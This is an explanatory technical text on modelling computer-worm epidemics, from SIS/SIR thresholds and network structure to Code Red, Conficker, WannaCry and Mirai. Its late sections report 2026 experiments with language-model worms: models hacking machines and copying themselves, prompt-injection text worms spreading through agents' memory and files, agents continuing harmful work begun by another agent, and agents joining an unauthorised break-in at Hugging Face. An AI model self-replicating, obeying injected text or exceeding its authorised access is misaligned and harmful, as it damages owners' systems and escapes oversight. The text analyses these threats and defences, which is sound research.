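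The Netherlands is a possible exception. Its consumer Internet providers accounted for 72% of the country's infections in 2010 but only 37% in 2013, while the share changed little in most other countries. Relative to infections elsewhere in the country, those on the providers' networks fell by a factor of more than four. The two largest Dutch providers ran their own cleanup programmes, which may explain the difference, but nobody tested this.

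Warning customers was often not enough to keep their computers clean. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after cleaning. In Finland, the national response team sent about 100,000 notices for some 25,000 infected targets in 2009, or about four per target, according to Ilta-Sanomat. Finland nevertheless had consistently low infection rates, and its providers had been working with the authorities on cleanup since 2005.

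### A removal rate that changes over time

The two-piece curve doesn't separate new infections from removals. Märtens and colleagues, a team that included Asghari and van Eeten, tried to do so with the same sinkhole records. They started from the SIS model, in which a cleaned computer is open to infection again, and let the removal rate change over time:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a) − γ(t)a

This equation has an exact solution. Substituting u = 1/a turns it into

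du/dt = K − (K − γ(t))u

which is linear. Let ρ(t) be the total of K − γ from the start up to time t, and let a₀ be the infected share at the start. Multiplying both sides by e^ρ(t), integrating and turning u back into a gives

a(t) = e^ρ(t) / (1/a₀ + K ∫ e^ρ(s) ds)

with the integral running from 0 to t. Märtens and colleagues kept K constant, because the worm's methods of spreading hardly changed after the records began. They described the accumulated removals by a polynomial and let the computer find the coefficients.

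A rising γ can represent better cleaning, but also owners patching or scrapping computers. An infection that ends almost as soon as it begins has nearly the same effect as immunity, so the model can approximate SIR while still allowing reinfection. It can also describe a worm that comes back after its peak, which SIR can't. Infections on at least one provider's network followed this pattern.

The SIR model, with four parameters, fitted the worldwide count as well as the new model did with five. The new model fitted better for most of the 40 countries tested, partly because the number of infections in some of them was nearly constant towards the end. It also fitted better for most of the 30 networks with the most infections, although the data from four of these were too irregular for any model to fit.

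The fitted removal rate is low at first, rises steeply and then levels off. The published coefficients make it doubtful that this curve reflects the history of the cleanup. In the five-parameter fit to the worldwide count, γ is negative for roughly the first eight months, which is impossible for a removal rate. The worm was evidently growing faster in 2009 than the constant K allowed, and the polynomial for γ went negative to compensate. That K corresponds to a doubling time of about 16 weeks, whereas Conficker infected more than a million computers in its first five or six weeks.

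Märtens and colleagues also had to assume the size of the vulnerable pool, because nobody knew how many computers were vulnerable. They assumed that infections peaked at 90% of the pool. Infections and removals balance at the peak, so K(1 − 0.9) = γ and K/γ is 10. If they had put the peak at 50%, K/γ would have been 2. The records therefore can't show how far above the threshold Conficker was at its peak, or how many more computers owners would have had to patch to bring it down sooner.

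Märtens and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about security practice from the fitted values. They suggest letting K vary too when a worm's spread rate changes. That would suit Conficker's first months, when the operator was adding new ways to spread, but the sinkhole records begin only in February 2009, after the update that let the worm spread through USB drives and password guessing.

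## Network structure and machines that are never patched

The calculations so far assume that an infected computer can reach every other computer in the pool. Inside a company, firewalls block many of these connections. A virus that mails itself to the addresses it finds on a computer can reach only those addresses. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié point out in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that the way malware looks for targets determines the network over which it spreads. The same office computers can form quite different networks for an email virus and a worm that probes random addresses.

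### The network threshold

Draw each computer as a point and link two computers if they can infect each other. Let β be the rate at which an infected computer infects one particular neighbour, and let γ again be the removal rate. The outbreak dies out if

βλ₁ < γ

Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every linked pair of computers and a 0 for every other pair.

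In simple networks, one can find λ₁ by hand by choosing positive weights for the computers so that every computer's neighbours have weights that add up to the same multiple of its own weight. That multiple is λ₁.

If all n computers are linked to each other, each can be given a weight of 1. Every computer has n − 1 neighbours, so λ₁ = n − 1. The condition is then β(n − 1) < γ, which in a large pool is the uniform-mixing threshold K < γ.

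For a hub, such as a file server, connected to n leaves that have no other links, λ₁ = √n. If the hub has a weight of √n and each leaf has a weight of 1, the leaves' weights add up to n, which is √n times the hub's weight. Each leaf's only neighbour is the hub, whose weight is √n times the leaf's own. An infected hub can infect n leaves, but each leaf can infect only the hub, so infections multiply in proportion to n over two steps, or √n per step.

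With 10,000 leaves, λ₁ is 100, although the average computer has only two links. The worm is therefore guaranteed to die out only when β is below γ/100, not γ/2 as the average would suggest. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that λ₁ never exceeds the number of links of the best-connected computer, which provides a quick check for networks too complicated to analyse by hand. For the hub, this check is safe but far too cautious, since it gives 10,000 instead of 100.

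Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, proved that λ₁ plays the same role in the SIS model, the SIR model and many others, including models with an incubation period, and that only the constant multiplying it differs between models.

The outcome above the threshold is less certain. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) uses a common definition, by which an infection persists and can break out across the network once β/γ exceeds 1/λ₁. Draief and colleagues show that this may not happen if computers become immune after an infection. Their example is a ring, in which each computer has two neighbours and λ₁ is 2. Suppose that an infected computer has a 60% chance of infecting each neighbour before its removal. Multiplying 0.6 by λ₁ gives 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1. But the worm can spread only outwards in two directions, and it stops in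 each direction the first time it fails to infect the next computer. It reaches four computers on average, including the first, even in a ring of a million.

Below the threshold the outbreak is small compared with the network, though it can be larger than under uniform mixing. For the hub with 10,000 leaves, a 0.9% chance of infection along each link puts the worm at 90% of the threshold. On average, the worm then reaches 90 leaves if the hub is infected first, and fewer than two computers in total if a leaf is infected first.

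### When the threshold vanishes

In 2001, the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argued in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* that some networks have practically no threshold. They started from records of 814 computer viruses between 1996 and 2000. Most died out within two months. The rest infected only a tiny share of computers but typically lasted six to 14 months, even though antivirus software could usually recognise a new virus within days or weeks. Under uniform mixing, a virus can stay this rare for long only if R is barely above 1, and it seems unlikely that this was true of every surviving virus.

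Their explanation is that the network has hubs. A link is more likely to lead to a computer with many links, and once infected, that computer can pass the virus on to many others. If k is the number of links a computer has, and angle brackets mean the average over all computers, the threshold condition becomes

β/γ < ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

When every computer has k links, the threshold is 1/k. In a scale-free network, the share of computers with k links falls only as a power of k, typically with an exponent between 2 and 3, so a few computers have a very large number of links. As the network grows, its largest hubs gain more links, so ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit and the threshold approaches zero.

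A slow virus can survive in a scale-free network, but it remains rare. With an average of six links per computer, their formula gives an infected share of about 7% at β/γ = 0.1 and 0.25% at β/γ = 0.05. If every computer had exactly six links, the threshold would be 0.17 and both viruses would die out.

This fits the records, but it isn't the only possible explanation. The IBM group had attributed the same slow spread to people swapping disks within small circles. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani had no map of who emailed whom, so they inferred that the contacts resembled the Internet's wiring, partly because the model matched the data under that assumption.

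Real networks are finite, so their threshold is above zero, by an amount that depends on the exponent. In *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that with an exponent of 2.5 and 10,000 computers, the threshold is roughly a tenth of that in a uniform network with the same average number of links. With an exponent of 3, the threshold falls much more slowly as the network grows. For the network with six links on average, their formula gives 0.072 for 10,000 computers and 0.048 for a million. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) warns against ignoring the hubs just because the threshold is above zero.

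Models of Code Red and Slammer can ignore network structure because both worms probed random addresses, which made their network close to fully connected. The vanishing epidemic threshold matters for malware that spreads through existing contacts, such as email viruses and worms that use the logins stored on each machine.

### Choosing which computers to patch

If a network has hubs, patching computers at random wastes most of the effort. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Immunization of complex networks* compared random and targeted patching in SIS simulations with β/γ = 0.25 and about six links per computer. In a network without hubs, making 38.5% of the computers immune ended the infection, whether they were chosen at random or by number of links. In a scale-free network, which has hubs, the infection survived even when a random half of the computers were immune, but immunising the best-connected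 16% ended it. The paper's approximate formula had predicted 7%, so it underestimates how many computers targeted patching must cover.

They also tried random patching on a map of part of the Internet with 6,313 nodes. Making a quarter of the nodes immune reduced the infected share by less than half.

Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks*, simulated outbreaks on six networks that they built from a large retailer's traffic records. One linked 60,825 machines through a remote-login service. An outbreak that would have infected 97% of these machines reached only 1% after the researchers secured the 50 with the most links. Securing 50 machines at random would hardly have lowered λ₁. In two larger networks, with 287,000 and 620,000 machines, the best defence with a similar budget still left 11% infected.

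Prakash and colleagues caution that a computer with few links can matter a great deal if it connects two otherwise separate groups. This made little difference in the retailer's networks, because the computers with the most links were also the ones that connected groups. Choosing computers with a method designed to find these connections lowered λ₁ about as much as choosing those with the most links.

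The retailer's result depends on how the researchers defined a link. They linked two machines if the records showed traffic between them, but a worm can also probe machines that its host has never contacted. Securing 50 hubs would therefore work this well only if firewalls restricted every machine to its usual connections. Otherwise, the network is again close to fully connected and has no hubs to target.

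Targeting hubs also works less well if they don't spread the worm faster than other machines. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* compares the usual model, in which an infected hub attacks all its neighbours at once, with one in which every infected machine is equally infectious. Immunising a small share of the hubs slowed the outbreak sharply in the first model but only slightly in the second. The second model is closer to a worm that sends a fixed number of probes per second, which hubs still catch sooner but don't spread faster.

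### Dividing a network into segments

Firewalls can lower λ₁ without fixing any vulnerabilities. If they divide a fully connected pool of N computers into m equal segments and block all traffic between segments, each computer can infect only N/m − 1 others, so λ₁ falls by a factor of about m.

If a Code Red infection lasts a day, the worm needs at least 8,300 vulnerable computers within reach to keep spreading. Dividing the 360,000 vulnerable computers into 44 isolated segments would leave about 8,200 in each, just below the threshold, even if none were patched.

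Real firewalls let some traffic through. With 100 segments, an infected computer would infect 0.43 others in its own segment on average. R would then stay below 1 only if the firewalls let through no more than 1.3% of the probes between segments.

Dividing a network into segments separated by firewalls works against a worm that probes the whole Internet, because the firewalls stop most of its probes. It works much less well against a worm that aims mostly at nearby addresses, as Code Red II did. If a worm sends all its probes into its own segment, R depends on the proportion of addresses there that belong to vulnerable computers. Dividing the network doesn't change that proportion, so R stays the same, though the worm can't infect more than one segment.

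If administrators block traffic between segments only after an outbreak has begun, the worm can still infect every vulnerable computer in the segments it has already entered.

Where blocking traffic would disrupt normal work, administrators can split the hubs. Chernikova and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly moving half the links of the most connected machine to a new machine. Fifty such splits lowered λ₁ by 40% to 50% in four of the six networks. This slowed the simulated worm but rarely brought it below the threshold.

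### WannaCry and the dormant state

The worm in these simulations followed the SIIDR model, in which each computer is susceptible, infected, infected but dormant, or recovered. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) analysed the model and fitted it to WannaCry in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*. They added the dormant state because the pauses between attacks from the same computer varied much more than would be expected at a constant attack rate.

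Let S, I and L be the numbers of susceptible, actively infected and dormant computers. Active computers become dormant at rate σ and wake up at rate ω:

dS/dt = −KSI/N

dI/dt = KSI/N − γI − σI + ωL

dL/dt = σI − ωL

Recovered computers accumulate at rate γI and never catch the worm again.

Dormancy slows the outbreak but doesn't change the threshold. An active period lasts 1/(γ + σ) on average and ends in recovery with probability γ/(γ + σ). A computer therefore goes through (γ + σ)/γ active periods on average, for a total active time of 1/γ, the same as without dormancy. R is still K/γ when the whole pool is open, and the condition for other networks is still βλ₁ ≤ γ.

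The equations assume that a dormant computer cannot recover. That seems unrealistic, because an owner can clean a computer while the worm is inactive. If dormant computers recover at the same rate γ as active ones, R becomes

R = (K/γ) · (γ + ω)/(γ + ω + σ)

With the average values fitted to one of the WannaCry runs (K = 0.16, γ = 0.11, σ = 0.79 and ω = 0.06 per time step), the original formula gives 1.45 and the new one gives 0.26. The model's threshold therefore depends heavily on whether owners can clean dormant infections.

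The data came from 15 runs of WannaCry on an isolated network of 51 virtual machines. The worm's number of scanning threads and the pause between scans varied from run to run. The researchers compared models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so a lower score is better. SIIDR had the lowest score in 14 of the 15 runs. SEIR, an SIR model with an incubation period, won the remaining one. These are the scores for a run with four threads and half a second between scans:

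| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SI | 277 |
| SIS | 76 |
| SIR | −45 |
| SEIR | −143 |
| SIIDR | −166 |

The comparison is consistent but based on very small outbreaks, with WannaCry infecting only five to ten machines in each run before stopping. The SI model can't reproduce an outbreak that stops while susceptible machines remain, which probably accounts for much of its poor score. Chernikova and colleagues suggest that some of the uninfected machines may have been immune. They also found that quite different parameter values could fit some runs equally well.

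The fitted γ is weak evidence of how quickly people remove WannaCry. The researchers counted a machine as recovered if it made no further attacks before the recording ended, and they describe no patching or cleaning during the runs.

### The computers that remain open

A high average patching rate can hide the never-patched computers that matter most. If owners patch 90% of the pool and never patch the other 10%, s cannot fall below 0.1. With K = 1.8 an hour, an infected computer then still causes 0.18 new infections an hour, so the worm dies out only if infections last less than about 5.6 hours on average. If only 1% of computers are never patched, the limit is 2.3 days.

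Owners who never patch are probably also slow to clean. Suppose half of the remaining 10% of computers belong to people who clean an infected computer after one day on average, and half to people who take 30 days. The average infection then lasts 15.5 days and R is 67. Because almost all the remaining spread comes from the computers that take 30 days to clean, R would fall only to 66 if the faster owners cleaned twice as fast, and to about 65 if they patched all their computers.

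Unpatched computers also tend to be in the same places, as the national figures for Code Red and Conficker suggest. If 90 of 100 equal-sized company networks are fully patched and the other ten are not patched at all, the average is again 90%. A worm that probes random addresses finds one-tenth as many targets as it would have before patching. But inside the ten unpatched networks, a worm that probes only its own network finds every computer vulnerable and spreads as fast as if nobody had patched anywhere.

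The network threshold leads to the same conclusion, because a network's λ₁ is never smaller than that of any part of it. If 1,000 unpatched machines can all reach each other, λ₁ is at least 999, no matter how thoroughly people patch the rest.

### Mirai and its successors

Consumer devices are the clearest case of machines that hardly anyone patches. Mirai infected more than 600,000 of them in 2016, according to Chernikova and colleagues. It got into cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. A new password would have kept it out, but many owners didn't know their device had one, and on some devices they couldn't change it. Many manufacturers offered no updates, or only ones that owners had to install themselves.

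Mirai ran only in memory, so restarting a device removed it, but the device was usually infected again soon afterward. If 600,000 infected devices each sent ten probes a second, every Internet address would receive one about every 12 minutes. Even if it took several probes to guess the right password, a device restarted once a day would still spend most of the day infected. The SIS model describes this case, in which cleaning devices without closing the vulnerability barely reduces the number of infections.

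The infection therefore effectively lasts until the owner replaces the device, changes the password or puts it behind a firewall. People also keep connecting new insecure devices. If they connected 1,000 a day and each stayed in use for three years, about 1.1 million would be online at any time.

Mirai's author published its source code in autumn 2016, and other people have been producing variants ever since. Satori, which appeared in 2017, exploited flaws in home routers instead of relying on passwords, so changing the password protected a device from Mirai but not from Satori. Each variant is a fixed worm, but new variants can keep infecting devices that their owners had secured against earlier ones.

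Devices infected with Mirai searched for new victims, but a separate server installed the program on them. More infected devices found more victims, so the outbreak still grew like an epidemic. But shutting down that server would have stopped new infections at once, even if every device remained vulnerable.

Botnets of this kind (networks of infected devices under one operator's control) were larger than ever in 2025 and early 2026. Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, grew in spring 2025 after its operators broke into a router manufacturer's update server and used it to distribute their malware. Aisuru set records for attack traffic that year. Kimwolf, a related botnet, had taken over roughly two million Android devices by early 2026, many of them cheap television boxes. Its operators reached these devices through proxy services that rent out household Internet connections, so the home router,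 which normally separates such devices from the Internet, didn't protect them.

When the operator's own servers infect devices, the rate of new infections does not depend on how many devices already carry the malware. If the servers infect c devices a day and owners clean infected devices at a daily rate γ, the number of infected devices settles at c/γ. Doubling the cleaning rate halves that number, but there is no threshold rate above which it falls to zero. To end the infections, someone has to secure the devices against infection or stop the servers.

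## Experiments with worms driven by language models

Someone had to write each variant of Mirai, which then spread unchanged. In 2026, researchers tested adaptive worms, in which a language model (an AI system that writes text and program code) works out how to attack each computer while the worm is running. Other researchers studied text-only worms that spread between AI assistants without using any software flaw.

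### A week on 33 machines

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an adaptive worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small devices. Every machine had at least one vulnerability of a kind common in real companies. These included published software flaws as well as weaknesses that a software update may not fix, such as default passwords and faulty settings.

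The worm used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and the model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI systems. The worm started on one machine and knew nothing about the others. It then ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated this 15 times, with these average results:

| Stage | Machines | Share of the network |
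|---|---|---|
| The worm identified the vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% |
| It took full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| It started a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues report the second figure as 73.8% of the network, but that percentage appears to be a share of the 31.3 machines whose vulnerability the worm had identified.

Only 44% of the attempts to exploit a vulnerability succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the worm had chosen a suitable method but made mistakes in carrying it out. Other copies could then retry the same machine. If all attempts had the same independent chance of success, three attempts on each machine would compromise 82% of them. After a week of retries, however, about ten machines on average remained uncompromised, so the failures must have been concentrated on certain machines.

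The average number of infected machines grew linearly at first, then more slowly. The worm took about five days to infect half the network. In the SI model, a worm that needs five days to infect half of 33 machines has a K of ln(33)/5, or 0.7 a day, about a sixtieth of Code Red's. The modeled worm would start more slowly than the real one did and reach 80% of the machines by the end of the week.

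The way the researchers supplied computing power may explain part of the difference. All 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, so each run could make about ten requests to the model at a time, however many machines it had infected. Each computer infected with Code Red added its own capacity to send probes, whereas each new copy of this worm extended its reach but added no capacity for planning attacks. The worm probably also infected the easiest machines first, which would speed up the start and slow down the end. Thirty-three machines are also too few for much exponential growth, which in the SI model lasts only until the first handful are infected.

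### Vulnerabilities newer than the model

Three of the machines had vulnerabilities published in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. The worm could look up published information about these vulnerabilities while it ran, and 41 of its 67 attempts on the three machines succeeded. The success rate ranged from 13 of 27 on one machine to 15 of 17 on another.

A worm can therefore use a vulnerability that was not in its model's training data. It is less clear whether the worm could have found the information by itself, because the test network had no direct Internet access and the worm relied on a prepared collection of documents. Two of the three vulnerabilities help only an attacker who already has limited access to a machine, so a worm would first need another way to get in.

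Guan and colleagues argue that patching the known vulnerabilities a worm exploits has been enough to interrupt its spread until now, but that closing one vulnerability will not protect a machine from an adaptive worm. On their network, a single patch would have protected only one or a few of the 33 machines, whereas a single patch protected every vulnerable machine from Code Red. But they didn't patch any machines during the runs to test the worm's response. If a machine had only one usable vulnerability, closing it would have protected that machine completely.

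They also expect such a worm to exploit new vulnerabilities within hours of publication, before most owners can patch. Attackers exploited one of the three vulnerabilities within ten hours, but the experiment didn't measure how long the worm would need.

### The distance from real networks

These results may not carry over well to a real company, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge most of the reasons. Every machine in the experiment was vulnerable, so the worm spent no time on secure ones. Each target required hundreds of requests to the model. If nine in ten machines were secure and the worm spent as long on each of them as on a vulnerable one, it would spread at about a tenth of the speed.

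The network had no antivirus software or active monitoring either, although the worm made no effort to hide and left recognisable traces. Because nobody removed any copies, we cannot estimate a removal rate from the runs, and therefore cannot calculate R. The network was also flat, meaning every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call the worst case.

The shared GPUs also made the main runs easier by giving the worm computing power from the start, so it never had to install its model on a captured machine. The researchers tested that step separately, on machines to which the worm already had full access. The worm installed a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). It successfully started a copy that relied on the shared GPUs in 30 of 32 attempts.

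Tests under more realistic conditions have had mixed results. Guan and colleagues cite a July 2025 assessment in which none of 17 models completed an attack against state-of-the-art defences. They also cite a later test in which an AI system outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a live company network. That system used large commercial models and didn't copy itself, but its result suggests that such programs can also succeed outside artificial networks. The July 2025 assessment is also weaker evidence now, because models have improved quickly since.

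### Copying the whole model

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, measured some of the improvement in language models' ability to hack computers and copy themselves. Its paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), describes a test in which a model had one target computer with one easy vulnerability and no defences. The model had to take over the target, copy a complete language model onto it and get the copy to answer requests. The commercial models couldn't copy themselves because their developers don't release the weights, so they copied the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B.

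Air and colleagues left out runs in which the model refused the task. The last column of this table counts those runs as failures.

| Model | Working copies | Share of runs without refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
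| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Refusals slow a worm, because a copy that refuses infects nothing. But they are a weak defence against a determined attacker, who can reword the prompt or choose a model that seldom refuses.

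In a further test, Qwen3.6-27B spread along a chain of computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and each copy took over the next computer through a different vulnerability. But the researchers had set up each computer to give the copy on it the location of the next target. The test therefore showed that a copy can make further copies, but didn't measure how many targets a copy would find by itself. R depends on that number as well as on the success rate.

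This design also limits infection to computers with a powerful GPU. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with 27 billion parameters is 54 gigabytes, while Slammer fitted into one small packet. Defenders should be able to notice transfers of that size fairly easily. The Toronto worm avoided both problems on machines without a GPU, because the copies there sent requests to a model running on other machines. Those copies would presumably have stopped working if defenders had cut off every machine that ran the model.

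### Worms made of text

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read files, send messages or run programs. It receives its owner's instructions and text written by strangers in the same form, and it can't reliably tell them apart. A text worm is a passage that exploits this weakness to get an agent to save it and pass it on to other agents.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested such a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. In 63% of 2,250 trials, run on a private network with five language models, the agent saved the worm's text, carried out the attacker's test command and passed the text on. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. An adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, which other developers wrote independently, so the weakness isn't just a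 bug in OpenClaw.

From these rates, Zhang and colleagues calculated what they call the basic reproduction number. They assumed that an infected agent contacts five others in each cycle of interaction:

5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5

5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5

This formula leaves out how long an infection lasts, so it gives K, the spread rate per cycle, and not R. A worm with a K of 0.5 would still spread if infections lasted 20 cycles, because each infected agent would infect ten others. If owners removed each infection within a fifth of a cycle on average, even a worm with a K of 4.2 would die out.

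Zhang and colleagues include the duration in a separate calculation with the SIS model. If owners clear 5% of infected agents per cycle, the ratio of spread to removal is between 21 and 32, depending on the language model. The infected share then settles at 95% to 97%, in line with the formula 1 − γ/K. If owners cleared half per cycle, the share would still settle at 37% to 58%.

Only the success rates in these calculations were measured. The model assumes the removal rates, the five contacts and uniform mixing. If an agent always met the same five others, it could infect at most five, however long its infection lasted, and R would lie between the published value and five. The spread through 40,000 agents that Zhang and colleagues describe is a projection. In their longest tests, which allowed at most five agents in a row, the worm passed through 3.0 to 4.8 on average, depending on the route.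 It got least far when each agent had to write out the text itself, because the wording became weaker with every copy.

### Tracing who infected whom

An attacker's text can also spread between assistants that never contact each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulations in which people asked their own AI assistants to read and write files and then exchanged the files. An assistant that read an infected file could save the attacker's text in its memory and later put it into a new file.

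The largest simulations had 30 assistants, three infected files at the start and 51 to 55 time steps. The researchers ran three of these simulations with each of four language models. They traced most infections to an earlier assistant, so they could count how many others each assistant had infected.

| Language model | R for infections in steps 0–15 | R for infections in steps 16–30 | Assistants infected by the end |
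|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | 0.9 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 | 0.6 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 | 0.7 | 90–100% |

Unlike the figures of 4.2 and 2.0, these depend on how long assistants stayed infected, because they count every infection an assistant caused before the run ended. But nobody cleaned any assistants, so each infection lasted until the simulation ended. The small groups also kept R low. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the text had reached 29 of the 90 assistants in the three runs by step 15. Even if those 29 had caused every infection, they would have averaged only about three each. The early R could be higher in a larger population.

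Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no one, and the most active 20% caused 69% of the infections. The three assistants that infected the most others also had the files with the most readers in their runs. One file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 steps, and these infections and the ones they led to made up 22 of the 30 in its run.

Epidemiologists describe such unevenness with a dispersion parameter, which is smaller when fewer individuals cause most of the spread. Estimates for SARS and COVID-19 lie between about 0.1 and 0.6. The value for Kimi-K2.6 was 0.37, but with GPT-5.6 Luna no assistant infected more than three others and the spread was not unusually uneven. These values come from only three runs per model, and one assistant that infected 19 others raised the early R for Kimi-K2.6.

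Uneven spreading makes an outbreak more likely to die out by chance. At R = 2.12, the unrounded early value for Kimi-K2.6, the formula 1/R gives an outbreak that starts with one infected assistant a 47% chance of dying out. With a dispersion of 0.37, the chance rises to 68%. Outbreaks that survive their first few infections can still become large.

The attack depended heavily on an outside service run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent their new files to this service, which put a fresh copy of the text into each one. The researchers tested the attack without the service on only one language model, where the text infected 21% of assistants in small groups. Finding a text that worked was expensive for some models. It took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost.

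### Incidents outside these experiments

According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, while it was training its models against attacks, instructions emerged that could copy themselves into emails, files and chat messages. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tools. Other researchers found 506 posts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that contained hidden instructions for AI readers. A post can contain such instructions without copying itself, so these posts are not evidence of a worm.

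In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, cite an outside investigation that found about 1,200 agents using an unauthorised message board and about 700 taking part in the attack. The plan may have spread from agent to agent like an infection, but Wu and colleagues point out that the agents could also have found the board independently or received the same information at the start.

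### What a patch means for an agent

A text worm exploits its victims' readiness to follow instructions, which also makes them useful. No update can remove this readiness completely, but warnings can weaken it. Zhang and colleagues added security rules to the agents' settings, using texts that OpenClaw users had published. The strictest rules cut the worm's success rate from 65% to 37% on four language models. Per contact, that slows the worm about as much as fully protecting 43% of the agents.

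The comparison becomes less favourable when contacts repeat. A patched computer resists Code Red however often the worm probes it, but an agent with a 37% chance of infection at each contact has a 90% chance of being infected after five contacts, if the chances are independent, which they may not be. Repeated attempts raised the success rate on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%, but one assistant in the file-sharing simulations read six infected versions and never saved the attacker's message.

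Restricting what an agent can do comes closer to a real patch. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that keeps the agent's file changes in a temporary area and deletes them when the session ends. With the sandbox on, the worm could not save itself and its success rate fell to zero. But Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable configuration files online, and none had the sandbox switched on. These files may not represent all users, since most people don't publish their settings.

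Zhang and colleagues tested a less thorough restriction, which limited the commands that agents could run. The attacker's test command always failed, but agents still saved the worm's text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. An owner who checked only for harmful commands would miss the infection.

Another defense is to check what goes into an agent's memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a filter that looked for instructions from anyone other than the user. It caught every infected memory from the main attack but also flagged four of 24 harmless ones. The paper does not show that the filter would catch texts written to avoid it.

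Developers also have to test whether agents will continue harmful work that is already under way. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks that another agent had already begun in a harmful way. The agents carried out prohibited actions in 40% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The rate was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harmful action directly. A model that refuses direct requests may therefore still follow a worm's instructions if they are presented as work in progress. Wu and colleagues supplied the harmful beginnings themselves, so they measured susceptibility rather than spread.

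Worms driven by language models are harder to remove than Code Red, which a restart cleared. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the worm's text was still in the agent's settings after five restarts in all 90 trials. Erasing an assistant's memory removes the text from that assistant but not from the files it has already written. The next infected file it reads can reinfect it, much as USB drives brought Conficker back to cleaned computers.

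## The threshold for a worm that can switch vulnerabilities

A fixed worm can infect fewer machines as owners close the few vulnerabilities it uses. A machine stays open to an adaptive worm as long as it has any vulnerability the worm can use, including those published after the worm's release. The threshold is still R = Ks/γ = 1, but the share s of machines open to infection now depends on all these vulnerabilities together.

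Suppose there are 20 usable vulnerabilities and owners have closed each of them on 95% of machines. A fixed worm that uses one of them can infect 5% of machines. If the vulnerabilities are closed independently, all 20 are closed on 0.95^20, or 36%, of machines, and the other 64% are open to an adaptive worm. Its R is almost 13 times as high as the fixed worm's. To reduce the open share to 5%, owners would have to close each vulnerability on 99.7% of machines.

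### A pool that refills

New vulnerabilities keep appearing, so machines that were closed can open again. Let w be the number of new usable vulnerabilities that appear on an average machine each year, at random times, and let τ (tau) be the mean time that each stays open. At any moment a machine has wτ open vulnerabilities on average. If they are independent, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that it is zero is e^(−wτ). The exposed share is therefore

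s = 1 − e^(−wτ)

and the worm dies out only if

K(1 − e^(−wτ)) < γ

If w is 2 a year and τ is 30 days, then wτ is 0.16 and about 15% of machines are exposed at any moment. A worm that spreads as fast as Code Red, with infections that last a day, dies out only if fewer than 2.3% of machines are exposed. To reach that level, owners would have to close each vulnerability within about four days on average.

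| New usable vulnerabilities per machine per year (assumed) | Exposed if τ is 4 days | Exposed if τ is 30 days | Exposed if τ is 70 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 7.9% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 15% | 32% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 34% | 62% |

When the exposed share is small, it is approximately wτ, so patching twice as fast reduces it as much as halving the rate of new vulnerabilities.

Only 15% of machines are exposed on any one day, but 89% are exposed at some point during a year. A worm that survives that long can reach most of the network, even if owners close each vulnerability within a month on average. Patching a computer permanently protects it against a fixed worm, but with an adaptive worm, owners have to keep patching new vulnerabilities just as quickly for as long as any copy survives.

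### Vulnerabilities that cluster

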